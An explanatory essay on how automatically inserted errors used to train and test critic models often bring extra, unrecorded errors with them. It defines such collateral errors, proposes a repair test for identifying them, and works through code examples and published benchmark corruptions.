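# Unintended extra errors when flaws are inserted automatically to train and test critics

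## How errors are inserted on purpose to train and test critics

In machine learning, a critic is a model that reads an answer, a computer program or a document and reports the errors in it. Developers build critics to help people check what other models write, to review code and, more recently, to referee scientific papers. To train or test a critic, they need items with known errors, but such items are scarce. Many developers therefore make their own by deliberately putting an error into something correct, and then see whether the critic finds it. The deliberate change is called a corruption or injection, and the person, program or model that makes it is called the injector.

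### The pipeline

The developer starts with an item that they believe is sound, usually without proof. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors planted in research papers, uses papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, on the grounds that peer review sets at least a baseline of quality. The team wanted clean papers because a model might otherwise report a mistake already in the paper and lose credit for missing the planted one.

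The next step is to insert an error. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a Python function that returns the *n*-th term of an arithmetic progression with first term *a* and common difference *d*. The correct version computes *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*. The corrupted version differs only in computing *a* + (*n* − 2)*d*. With *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, the correct function returns 9 and the corrupted one returns 7.

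The injector also produces a label, a record of the error it just inserted. A label can contain a sentence of explanation, a location in the text, an error category or a corrected version, and many labels contain several of these. For the function above, a label might read "the formula subtracts 2 where it should subtract 1". The recorded error is the error that the label describes.

The critic receives only the corrupted version, without the original or the label, so it must find the error as a reviewer would. It returns one or more reports, and a matching rule (a person's judgement, a text comparison or a second language model) determines whether any of them refers to the recorded error. In a test, the critic's score is the share of recorded errors it found. In reinforcement learning, the match result contributes to a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to make some outputs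 more likely and others less likely.

Some developers skip the comparison during training and have the critic reproduce the label directly. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical statements translated into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Each faulty translation in the training data came with the category, location and correction of its error, and the critic learned to write all three.

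### Why developers do not simply collect real errors

Real errors are plentiful, but somebody has to find and describe each one before it can serve as a label. Xi and colleagues point out that even retraction notes often don't specify the error. They mention an earlier team that had people annotate retracted papers, which yielded 91 errors in 83 papers. The labels were definite, but the approach was "costly and difficult to scale". Xi and colleagues' own automated pipeline produced 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error.

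In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers of psychology papers with errors he had planted himself, because human reviews vary too widely in quality to serve as a standard. He knew a reviewer ought to catch these errors, so he could count catches and misses, but this method gave him no way to count false alarms.

Critiques are also hard to judge, because they are free text and the person rating them may be less able to assess the code than the critic is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, lists several problems with having paid raters compare critiques of unmodified answers. Style can sway the raters' preferences. They may be unable to validate an obscure claim, or may not notice an important problem that the critiques missed. Many answers also contain no severe problem,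 so comparing critiques of them does little to train a critic.

A known bug gives raters something definite to look for. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on any other question about the critique. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall for ordinary low-rated code, but agreed considerably more when the code came with an inserted bug and a description of it. The two sets contained different code, which may explain part of the difference, but this result also suggests that a known bug helps raters agree.

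### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is the historical precedent for training a critic on inserted errors. Its closest predecessor, from the same company, was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained models by imitation to criticise summaries and tested them on material that included summaries people had deliberately written to mislead. CriticGPT instead criticised code that ChatGPT had written in answer to real requests. It also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sampled outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the critic is trained to score well with the reward model.

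Most of the training data began with a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering, in which contractors edited a model-written program to introduce a subtle bug. They then explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also had access to a language-model critic, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler and harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The team updated the contractors' critic twice during collection, so much of the later data was adversarial to an early version of CriticGPT.

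The contractor who had inserted the bug then rated four critiques of the tampered program without knowing where each came from. Three came from models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that the same person did both jobs because someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell when a critique has caught it.

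The form had several questions, most of them on a scale from 1 to 7. One measured what McAleese and colleagues call critique-bug inclusion, which is whether a critique caught a specific bug specified beforehand. Contractors answered it separately for each bug they had inserted. They also judged whether the critique had missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three.

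That last question matters most here because the reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, in which critique-bug inclusion was one consideration. A contractor could check the code and rank a critique higher for reporting a real bug that they had not inserted, or had inserted without noticing, even though the bug was not in the label. Some evidence suggests that raters were open to this. They usually rated their own gold critiques too generously by the standard of independent raters, but they occasionally marked a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. The form allowed such credit but did not guarantee it, because raters find obscure claims hard to check.

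The resulting critics caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. On naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's answers, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But because it was trained on inserted bugs, CriticGPT did relatively better on them than on natural ones before McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lengthened its critiques. They also observed that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the insertions.

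To test whether the tampering was necessary, the team also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did markedly worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The team presented only automated evaluations of them, in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed less when they had no reference bug. They suspect that the reward model learned less from the inconsistent rankings and that this made the critic worse, which is a reasonable guess.

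### Letting a model insert the error

Having people insert bugs is slow and expensive, and the bugs they invent differ from those that models produce by accident. McAleese and colleagues found the inserted bugs more severe on average and harder for people to spot. They called training models to insert the bugs a natural next step, which might make the bugs more like a model's usual mistakes, but left it to future work.

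In *Critic-V*, which cites CriticGPT as its inspiration, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o insert one to five false details into correct answers to questions about images. Several models then criticised the altered answers, and a formula ranked the critiques, mainly by how well the reported errors overlapped with the inserted ones. They trained their critic on those rankings. *SPC* (2025) trains the injector as well as the critic. Its "sneaky generator" rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and the critic learns to catch it. To check that the rewritten step is wrong, the method compares how often a model reaches the right answer from each version. It accepts the pair if the success rate is at least 75% from the original step and zero from the rewritten one.

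The injectors in use are people, fixed rules and language models. For CriticGPT, human contractors inserted the errors. A fixed rule makes the same sort of small mechanical change every time, such as altering one constant or swapping one operator. Bottman and Oblomkov's corrupted programs are of this kind. Each differs from a correct program at a single site and fails a hidden test, which confirms that the change broke something. However, rules produce only a narrow range of errors. Wang and colleagues chose a language model for *FormalRx* because they thought it captures subtle differences of meaning that depend on the mathematical context, which rules miss.

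A language model can insert errors into almost any material. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave an injecting agent the full source text of recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning and asked it for errors of set types and severities, from a typo or a flipped sign to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper. A mechanical check accepted or rejected each proposed edit, and the agent tried again after a rejection. This produced the 357 errors in 30 papers used in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. A person and a model can also work together, as when Litvak planned and planted his 100 errors with Claude, Anthropic's model.

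(There is a way to get bugs without any injector. *BugPilot* (2025) asks coding agents to add features to existing software and keeps the bugs they cause by accident. These turned out to be more efficient training data for bug-fixing agents than bugs inserted on purpose.)

Contractors described bugs they had just made by hand. When a language model replaces the contractor, the label is more text from the same model, and it describes the intended bug. *Tricky²* (2026), which adds machine-made bugs to programs that already contain human ones, uses a typical prompt. It instructs the model to insert exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, preserve the existing bugs, leave comments and formatting alone, and return the type and character positions of the inserted code. The model's own answer cannot establish whether it followed these instructions.

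The scorer may also not need the label if the corrupted item is a program that can be run. Bottman and Oblomkov ask their model for an input on which the program fails, run the correct and corrupted versions on that input, and give the reward if the correct one runs and the other behaves differently. Any such input earns the reward, regardless of which flaw the injector meant to insert. A research paper or an image description cannot be tested this way, so the scorer relies on the label. In *CADReview* (2025), which trains a critic for programs that describe three-dimensional shapes, one of the rewards depends on whether the critic named both the right block of code and the right type of error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well language models judge research designs, the instructions for the judging model state that the record of the planted flaw is authoritative.

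There is no longer a contractor who could look at the code and see that an unexpected comment was true. Litvak's results show roughly how many comments can then go unchecked. The best system in his test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and made 512 comments in all. Unless the system repeated itself a great deal, most of its comments were about something other than a planted error. Nobody checked whether those comments were correct. Some may have been false alarms, and some may have described mistakes that the psychologists had made themselves.

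Others could describe genuine errors that the injector introduced but did not record in its label. An automatic scorer that relies on the label will then give a critic no credit for reporting such an error, or will mark the critic wrong.

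## What counts as a collateral error

A collateral error is a genuine error that the corruption introduced and that the label does not record. To make this exact, let *E*(original) be the set of all errors in the item before the corruption, and *E*(corrupted) the set of all errors in it afterwards. Let *r* be the recorded error. Some other faults may exist only because of *r* and would disappear if someone repaired it. These are its consequences, and *K*(*r*) is the set of them. Then

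collateral errors = *E*(corrupted) − *E*(original) − {*r*} − *K*(*r*)

where each minus sign removes the members of one set from another. Subtracting *E*(original) takes out the pre-existing errors, which the corruption did not cause.

This definition relies on the label rather than the injector's intention, because only the label can be observed. For example, a language model may insert two errors and record only one, and nobody can tell whether the other was accidental.

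The formula assumes that an item has a definite set of errors, but software engineers have never quite agreed that it does. In *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, Bergstra (2012) observes that papers on software testing constantly use the word "fault" but hardly ever define it. Most writers mean a piece of a program that causes failures, but Bergstra points out that a claim about causes needs a comparison with a "better world" in which the fault is absent and most other things are the same. In *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili distinguish a failure, which is a wrong output that anyone can observe, from a fault, which is a person's hypothesis about which part of the program caused it. That hypothesis depends on what the person thinks the programmer intended and which other parts they assume to be correct.

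Someone who corrupts items on purpose knows which error they asked for and still has the original, so they can construct the comparison that someone debugging ordinary software has to imagine.

### A worked example

The function `mean_top(xs, k)` should return the mean of the *k* largest values in the list `xs`. If the list has fewer than *k* values, it should return the mean of all of them, and for an empty list it should return 0. The original reads:

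```python
def mean_top(xs, k):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    top = sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]
    return sum(top) / len(top)
```

Suppose a developer asks a language model to insert a sort-order bug. The model keeps the empty-list check and replaces the last two lines with these:

```python
    best = sorted(xs)[:k]
    return sum(best) / k
```

The label records that the function now sorts in ascending order, so it picks the smallest values instead of the largest. The label is correct, but the model also introduced a collateral error by changing the divisor from the number of values selected to *k*. For the list [4, 10] and *k* = 3, the function should return 7, but it returns 14/3, or about 4.67. The sort order doesn't affect this result, because the function selects both values either way.

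The two errors never affect the same input. When the list has more than *k* values, the function selects the wrong ones. When the list has fewer than *k*, the function divides by the wrong number. When the list has exactly *k*, the function returns the correct answer despite both errors. Tests that used only lists of *k* or more values would therefore never reveal the collateral error.

Whether the divisor is wrong depends on the specification. If `mean_top` were supposed to treat missing values as zeros, dividing by *k* would be correct and the original code would be wrong. A critic that sees only the code, without a specification, cannot tell whether the divisor is wrong.

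### The repair test

The set formula gives no method for finding the consequences of the recorded error, but the repair test does. The test undoes only the recorded error, leaves the rest of the corrupted item unchanged, and checks whether the reported fault remains. If the fault disappears, it was either a consequence of the recorded error or the same error described differently. If it remains, it is a candidate for a collateral error, and it counts as one if the reported error is genuine and the original does not contain it.

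Here are five reports that a critic might make about the corrupted `mean_top`:

| Report | Does it hold for the original? | Does it hold once the sort is repaired? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| It averages the *k* smallest values | No | No | Recorded error under another description |
| With *k* = 1 it returns the minimum | No | No | Consequence |
| It divides by *k* even if the list is shorter | No | Yes | Collateral error |
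| It crashes when *k* = 0 | Yes | Yes | Pre-existing error |
| It uses the name `best` instead of `top` | No | Yes | Harmless change |

The new variable name remains after the repair, but it is harmless because both lines use it. Both versions crash at *k* = 0, the original because it divides by the length of an empty list and the corrupted version because it divides by *k*. A check for *k* = 0 would fix either version, so it is reasonable to treat the crashes as the same error. Arguably the crash is not an error, since the specification does not define the mean of the zero largest values, but in either case the corruption did not introduce it.

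The test does not distinguish a consequence of the recorded error from the same error described differently, since the repair removes both. Roughly, a different description points to the same defect and calls for the same correction, while a consequence is a wrong result or a conflict that follows from the defect. This distinction does not affect which errors are collateral, but it matters for a matching rule, which determines whether someone who reports only that *k* = 1 returns the minimum has found the sorting error.

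The tester should repair only the recorded error. In `mean_top`, that means putting back `reverse=True` and leaving the divisor alone. Restoring the whole original would also remove the division by *k*, and every error the injector introduced would then look like a consequence of the recorded one. The tester therefore usually has to write a new version for the comparison, with the recorded error fixed and all the injector's other changes still in place.

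*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) defines precisely when a program still has a fault. A program's competence domain is the set of inputs on which it meets its specification, and a part of the program is a fault if some replacement for it adds inputs to that domain without removing any. For example, after the repair of the sort, and leaving *k* = 0 aside, `mean_top` is correct whenever the list has at least *k* values, and also when a shorter list is empty or sums to zero. Replacing the divisor with `len(best)` adds all the other short lists, so the divisor is a fault. Changing `best` back to `top` on both lines adds no inputs.

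*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure close to the repair test to study failed runs of language-model agents, in which one mistake often leads to another. To test whether an error of type A causes a later error of type B, the team has a language model rewrite the step that contains A, then replays the rest of the run with all tool results held at their original values. One judging model checks that A is gone, and the team discards the run if it is not. Another judges whether B is still there. The team keeps the link from A to B if removing A lowers the frequency of B, averaged over many runs, by more than a set threshold.

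Hou and colleagues check that the repair worked, which is worth copying because a botched repair would make a consequence look like a collateral error. But they look for tendencies between types of error, whereas the repair test has to classify one report about one item. A finished text also can't be replayed after a repair. The sentences elsewhere in the paper stay as they were, and a consequence is one that becomes correct, or stops conflicting with its surroundings, without anybody editing it.

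### Five published corruptions

Zubeldia and colleagues print examples of their corruptions of astrophysics papers with the original wording, the new wording and the recorded reason, which is enough to try the test on real material. (None of the verdicts below is theirs.)

One of the papers is about the core-Sérsic model, a formula for how a galaxy's brightness varies with distance from its centre. The paper concluded that "a substantial fraction" of the model's parameter space is physically inadmissible. The injecting agent added that the fraction was about 40%, and that "the remaining 75%" corresponded to acceptable models. The recorded error is that the two shares add up to 115%.

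Changing 75% to 60% makes the shares sum to 100%, but the sentence still gives two percentages where the original gave none. Unless the paper supplies those figures elsewhere, a critic that flags the 40% as unsupported has found a real collateral error. The benchmark's list of error types supports this reading because it includes "phantom evidence", with the example of an inserted remark about preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper.

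The unsupported figures still count as collateral errors, even though the agent may have included them because it needed two numbers to produce an impossible sum. The definition includes errors that the injector could not have avoided. The critic has only the corrupted paper, where the figures have no source.

A changed number usually gives a simpler result. Another paper used about 290,000 galaxies, and the agent changed this to about 29,000 in the body but not in the abstract. The recorded error is the disagreement between the body and the abstract. A critic might instead report that a single row of the paper's table lists 47,279 galaxies, more than the altered total. That report is true and isn't in the record, but restoring 290,000 in the body removes the conflict, so it is a consequence of the inserted error and not a collateral error.

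The tester has to restore the original value in the text that the injector changed. Changing the abstract to 29,000 would also make the abstract and the body agree, but the conflict with the table would remain and would look like a collateral error. A critic does not have the original, so it may well conclude that the abstract is wrong. Its report would then describe the recorded contradiction but propose the wrong correction.

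A deletion leaves no incorrect text to point to, but the tester can still apply the test by restoring what was deleted. In a formula that converts the brightness of carbon monoxide into a mass of gas, the agent deleted the term "−8.7", which sets the reference point for a galaxy's chemical composition. At that reference point, the correct formula gives a conversion factor of about 5, and the corrupted one gives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. A critic might report that the paper's gas masses cannot have come from this formula. Restoring the term resolves that complaint, so the complaint is a consequence of the deletion.

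It is less certain that deleting a qualifier creates an error. In one case the agent removed "Schechter-like" from "Schechter-like parametric model". Zubeldia and colleagues count this as a subtle error because the omitted words identify the class of model. However, the shortened sentence is still true. If we treat it as merely less specific, the recorded error *r* is not in *E*(corrupted), and a critic that doesn't flag it has not missed an error.

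In the fifth case, the agent added a sentence to the methods section of a paper about a radio telescope. According to this sentence, the researchers combined the data from all 12 baselines (pairs of antennas) in a "single stacked likelihood", which suppresses systematic errors and ensures consistent results across the baselines. The recorded error is that the analysis actually treated each baseline separately.

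Are the two claims about the benefits of stacking collateral errors? If the tester deletes the whole sentence, they vanish. If the tester only corrects the description of the analysis, so that the sentence refers to separate baselines, the claims remain and are even less plausible than before. One can defend calling them consequences, since they are claims about a procedure that never took place. One can also say that a joint analysis would not *ensure* consistency even if the researchers had done one, which would make that claim a separate error. The repair test does not settle this. (The sentence just before the insertion, which the agent left alone, begins "The length of these baselines are". That is a pre-existing error, and this benchmark does count typos.)

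### Where the test gives no clear answer

The stacked likelihood is a problem because its recorded error has more than one reasonable repair, and what remains afterwards depends on which repair is chosen. The same thing happens in programs. Diallo and colleagues give the example of a loop that should add up the array elements *a*[1] to *a*[*N*] but adds up *a*[0] to *a*[*N* − 1]. A programmer can shift the range of the loop, or keep the range and read *a*[*i* + 1] instead of *a*[*i*]. Either repair alone makes the program correct, but doing both makes the loop read one position too far.

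Suppose an injector had produced this program by shifting the range, and a critic reported that the loop reads the wrong element. By the definition of Diallo and colleagues, the critic is right, since a replacement at that place improves the program. But once the tester restores the range, the reported fault is gone and the suggested correction would do damage. Under the test, the report therefore counts as another description of the recorded error, which is sensible. Similarly, instead of restoring the descending sort in `mean_top`, one can keep the ascending sort and take the last *k* values, which works for every *k* from 1 upwards. A report that the function takes the wrong end of the list is therefore also about the recorded error.

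In the same loop, it is unclear what "the recorded error alone" includes. Shifting the range means changing both the starting value and the stopping condition, and Diallo and colleagues note that neither is a fault by itself, because no change to just one of them makes the program more correct. Bergstra likewise allows a single fault to occupy several places. If the agent had changed 290,000 to 29,000 in both the body and the abstract but recorded only the change in the body, repairing the body would leave the abstract wrong, and the test would count a collateral error. Most people would call this one false figure printed twice. Before applying the test, the tester has to decide whether the repair covers every place where the injector made the same change, and it usually should.

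One error can also hide another. Al-Bataineh (2025), in *Debugging the Undebuggable*, uses "masking" for cases where one fault causes a failure so severe that another fault has no visible effect. In his example, a program crashes before the step where a missing input check would have produced a wrong result. Repairing the crash exposes the second fault, so someone who judges repairs by running tests may reject a correct repair because it seems to cause a new failure.

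If the injector of `mean_top` had also renamed `top` to `best` on the first line but not on the second, the function would crash on every non-empty list, because `top` would no longer exist. The crash would remain after the sort was repaired, so it is clearly collateral. The recorded error, the ascending sort, is harder to classify. Changing the sort back would not enlarge the competence domain, because the function would crash either way, so on the strict definition the ascending sort is not a fault in this program. A reviewer reading the code would still call it a mistake, and would be right to mention it. The classification depends on whether *E*(corrupted) contains what is wrong with the program's behaviour or what is wrong with its text, and people who apply the set formula have to choose.

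Two changes that would each be an error alone can even cancel out. Suppose that the injector sorts in ascending order, takes the last *k* values and keeps the original divisor. The label records an ascending sort, but the function still returns the right answer for every *k* from 1 upwards, so the injection should be recorded as failed. Repairing only the sort would create a fault, because the function would then average the smallest values.

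A tester could guard against these cases by trying the injector's changes in every combination. This is feasible for two or three changes, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional change.

A pre-existing error can cause a different kind of confusion if it has no effect until the corruption triggers it, which Al-Bataineh calls cascading. Suppose the original program never calls `mean_top` with *k* = 0, and the injector changes the calling code so that it does. The program now crashes on some inputs, and repairing the recorded error stops the crash. A report that the program crashes on those inputs describes a consequence of the recorded error. A report that `mean_top` has no check for *k* = 0 may differ by only a few words, but it describes a pre-existing error and stays true after the repair.

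### What this means for counting errors

Inserting a number of errors does not produce an item with that number of errors. Khaireddine and Mili (2021), in *Quantifying Faultiness*, criticise software-testing researchers who make *N* small changes to a program and then declare that it has *N* faults. They made eight such changes to tcas, a program from a standard benchmark, and concluded that it would be wrong to say it then had eight faults. They also think the number of faults is the wrong measure of how faulty a program is.

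One reason is that different counts measure different things. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and Mili (2019), in *Fault Density, Fault Depth and Fault Multiplicity*, distinguish the number of faults in a program (its density) from the smallest number of repairs that would make it correct (its depth). Multiplicity is the number of elementary changes that one repair requires. The loop above has a density of 2, because there are two places where a repair would help, and a depth of 1, because one repair is enough. If we count only the small repairs discussed here and ignore *k* = 0, the corrupted `mean_top` has three such places: the sort order, the end of the list it takes values from, and the divisor. Two repairs make it correct, but the label records one error.

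Depth is the more useful idea for collateral errors. To count them, a tester can repair the recorded error, set aside any errors already in the original, and count the further repairs the item needs. The number of true reports that match no label can be too high, because several reports can describe the same collateral error and others describe consequences, or too low, if the critics missed some. The number of repairs also depends on the specification, on which repair of the recorded error the tester chose, and on how large a change counts as one repair, so anyone who publishes a figure needs to state all three.

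The share of corrupted items with at least one collateral error is a more reliable figure, because nobody has to decide whether the unsupported 40% and the unsupported 75% are one error or two. Someone would still have to decide how to classify a case like the stacked likelihood, and it would help if whoever publishes the share also reported how many items were that hard to classify.

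## Why automated corruption adds unrecorded errors, and how often

To insert an error, a language model has to choose a place, write the replacement, keep the rest of the item consistent and describe the change, and it can make an unintended mistake at any of these steps. Most of the evidence comes from developers' descriptions of their own pipelines. The developers seldom looked for unintended errors, so their descriptions show where such errors could occur much more clearly than how many did.

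### Where the extra errors come from

The simplest cause is that the injector writes out the whole item again, so it has to copy correctly every line that should stay the same. *Tricky²* had two models, GPT-5 and a smaller open one, return the complete modified program in a single answer. It checked the results only for syntax and compilation, and a slip such as `<` for `<=` passes both checks. The paper describes each of the 8,808 new programs as containing exactly one additional bug, but that is the number requested in the prompt, and it reports no count of the bugs the models actually inserted.

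*Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (Er, İlhan and Kuran, 2025) partly addresses how reliably a model returns the same program. Despite the title, the study tested bug repair rather than injection. Er and colleagues gave GPT-4 faulty Python programs for 20 small algorithmic problems and asked it to return working versions. They took three answers per problem at each of three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). The share of answers that worked was 0.70 at temperature 0, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 1. The overall fall, from 42 to 37 answers out of 60, could easily be chance.

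The results at temperature 0 are more informative, because the output should vary least there. Even so, seven of the 20 problems got both working and failing answers to the same prompt. The average textual similarity of the answers ranged from 0.40 for one problem to 1.00 for another, although the paper is unclear about whether it compares the answers with one another or with the correct program. (It also gives the total number of answers as 540, while its tables account for 180.)

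None of these figures is a rate of new errors, because a failed repair may only mean that GPT-4 left the original bug in place. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones probably copy more reliably. But the study gives a reason not to assume that an injector that worked well in one run will do so in the next.

An injector may also change several passages on purpose to introduce a single error. Xi and colleagues allowed this because they wanted errors that undermine a paper's central claims and still fit their surroundings. A model that weakens an assumption in a theorem might then adjust the proof and the abstract to match. Each supporting edit can contain a mistake of its own, though Xi and colleagues don't report a case where this happened. The invented 40% in the core-Sérsic paper is a small example of the same risk.

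An error that surfaces far from the edit can still be a consequence of the recorded error. In *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025), a benchmark of data-science programs, GPT-4o altered lines so that the program would crash. The crash can occur on a later, unaltered line because the program keeps running with a bad value until then. Repairing the altered line prevents the crash, so the crash is not a separate error.

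Asking for several errors at once causes further problems. In *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection*, Qwaider, Alhafni and colleagues (2025) wanted realistic student essays for training an automatic grader. They had GPT-4o write 3,040 correct essays and then add errors in the proportions typical of each proficiency level. They had derived these proportions from about 200 real essays, using 13 error categories.

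When the researchers asked GPT-4o to insert all the error categories together, the similarity between the requested and actual proportions never exceeded 20%. GPT-4o mostly ignored some categories, such as words wrongly split or run together. The similarity rose to as much as 86% when the researchers requested fewer categories per essay or left out the confusing ones. They then switched to inserting each type of error in a separate pass, but give no similarity figure for that method. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that separate passes help as much as shorter requests.

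Even a similarity of 100% would not rule out extra errors. Qwaider and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares only the proportions of the error types, so an essay with twice as many errors of every type as they requested would still score 100%. Separate passes can also add errors, because GPT-4o is prompted to rewrite the essay in each pass. An essay that needs all 13 types goes through at least 13 rewrites, and each could change something by accident.

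Edits can interfere with one another even when a pipeline avoids rewriting. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that review research papers. To insert the errors, a program marked the passages that could be changed and a model wrote replacements for some of them. Each of the 74 papers ended up with between 29 and 60 errors, with a median of 46. A second model vetted each edit separately, using passages from the untouched paper as evidence, and a program then applied all the approved edits together. One edit might change a sample size in the methods section, where the evidence against it is the same sample size in the results. A second edit that changed the results too would remove that evidence. The pipeline has no step that checks the finished paper for such combinations.

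There is some evidence that multiple bugs make a program harder to repair. In a small trial, *Tricky²* found that a model repaired fewer programs containing both a human bug and an inserted one than programs containing only one kind, and it repaired none of the mixed programs in C++. The bugs may interact, as the paper suggests, but two unrelated bugs would also be harder to repair than one because the model has to fix both.

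Injectors also produce types of errors that the developer did not request. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite mathematics problems so that each would contain a particular type of error, such as a missing condition or a contradiction. They report that "many synthetic questions exhibit multiple error types". Of these projects, this one comes closest to reporting collateral errors outright. But they don't say how many questions were affected, and some may have a single defect that fits two types. For example, a problem about a shop might be unrealistic because a condition is missing.

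Liang and colleagues then asked trained annotators to solve every question and label it afresh, so the labels describe the finished question and not the prompt. But the annotators could give each question only one label, for the earliest point where it goes wrong, so a second, independent error would go unrecorded even if they noticed it.

Wang and colleagues report a related kind of failure. A model produced 70,000 faulty translations from about 17,000 correct pairs of a mathematical statement and its Lean translation. About 14,000 of the faulty translations, or a fifth, did not compile, and Wang and colleagues discarded them. The requested error may have caused some of these failures, but others were presumably unrequested slips. A compiler can't detect an extra error that leaves the statement well formed, such as a second wrong inequality, so these errors could remain in the data.

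A program can also replace the wrong span of text. Nguyen and colleagues describe an edit meant to change the size of the number 5 × 10⁻⁶. Their program marked only part of the number for replacement, so the edited paper contained "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". Correcting the −12 to −6 would still leave an extra power of ten, so the leftover 10⁻⁶ is a collateral error under the repair test.

Xi and colleagues had the model quote each passage it was going to replace, then searched the paper for the quotation and dropped the error if they found nothing similar enough. By their counts, this removed 12% of the errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro that had reached this step and 21% of those from GPT-5. Because the match only had to be close, small misquotations could still get through. If the model misquoted a subscript and repeated the mistake in its replacement, the wrong subscript would enter the paper without appearing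 in the label's explanation. This possibility follows from the method, but Xi and colleagues do not report an instance.

These errors matter more because the label doesn't describe the finished item. In *Tricky²*, the model writes the label in the same answer as the program, and the label records what the model intended to do. The model also supplies the position of the inserted code. Xi and colleagues chose not to ask for positions, because earlier research had found that language models cannot give them consistently. Nguyen and colleagues' model also explained each error before software inserted the replacement into the paper, so the explanation could not mention a doubled exponent caused by the insertion.

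Wang and colleagues took more care with their labels, using a second model to check the label on each faulty translation that compiled and assign the category again. About 6% of the translations failed this check, which left 52,521. The check can correct a label that gives the wrong error, but the translation may still contain other errors that the label omits.

### Fixed rules compared with model rewriting

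A rule-based program avoids several of these problems because it changes only what its rules specify. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used such a program on worked solutions to multiplication problems and sudoku puzzles. In each solution it corrupted, the program randomly selected one to four steps. At each selected step, it inserted a wrong version, then "AH!", and then the original step as the correction. The developers therefore know the number and location of the errors without relying on a model's account.

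Rule-based injectors can still add unintended errors. The doubled exponent above came from a program that marked the wrong stretch of text, and a purely rule-based injector could make the same mistake. Qwaider and colleagues also built a more controlled injector to compare with GPT-4o. A small trained model predicts the likeliest type of error for each word, and a table of real students' mistakes determines how to misspell or alter the word. In their printed example, the corrupted essay also has a space before most commas and full stops, which the original does not. The software that splits the text into words probably left these spaces, and a critic that reported them would be right.

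Wang and colleagues preferred a model to rules because they thought rules miss subtle differences of meaning. Knowing where the errors are doesn't guarantee useful training data either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* found that training on synthetic errors did not teach models to correct their own. Qwaider and colleagues' comparison of a controlled injector with GPT-4o gives no clear winner. A grader trained with the injector's errors agreed better with the average of three human grades, while graders trained with GPT-4o's errors agreed better with the three grades individually. The test set had only about 33 essays, and the team measured how well each grader worked, not how accurate the error labels were.

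### What the existing audits measured

Two of these teams checked a sample of their inserted errors by hand. Xi and colleagues examined two errors in each of 59 papers, one from each injector. They judged 53 of the 59 errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro (90%) and 57 of the 59 from GPT-5 (97%) to be valid scientific errors. The other 8 of the 118 errors (about 7%) restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. In their discussion of limitations, they mention only 1 invalid error in 58, a figure from the subset of 29 papers that two people annotated independently.

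For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, one team member examined 40 of the 3,365 inserted errors, ten from each of four broad types, and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. Some of the doubtful cases were malformed numbers like the one above. Others were altered claims that nothing in the paper clearly contradicted, so they were unsupported but not provably wrong. The valid share was 82.5%, but with a sample of 40, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Some types are much rarer in the benchmark than in the sample, but adjusting for this only lowers the estimate to about 80%.

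These figures are useful, but they don't measure collateral errors. Both teams checked whether recorded errors were genuine. Nguyen and colleagues' auditor saw the original passage, its replacement, the explanation of the error and the evidence against it. That is enough to judge the recorded error, but the auditor would have needed the whole corrupted paper to look for others.

In the notation of the set formula, these audits test whether *r* belongs to *E*(corrupted), but not whether anything is left in *E*(corrupted) after subtracting the original errors, *r* and its consequences. The corrupted `mean_top` would pass such an audit. The function does sort in the wrong order, as labelled, so the auditor would count the error as valid without considering the divisor. A benchmark could therefore have only valid labels and still have a collateral error in every item, or have many invalid labels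 and no collateral errors if the failed insertions were harmless.

Xi and colleagues also report that they saw no case where the modified text made the paper inconsistent on the surface, which is some reassurance about careless edits. But they had instructed the model to keep its changes coherent, and an unintended error that fits its surroundings would not make the paper visibly inconsistent.

Neither team reports the share of papers that contain a collateral error. Liang and colleagues give no rate for mathematics problems, and *Tricky²* gives none for code. A rate for one kind of material would be a poor guide to another, such as summaries or translations, because the risk depends on the item's length and how much of it the injector rewrites.

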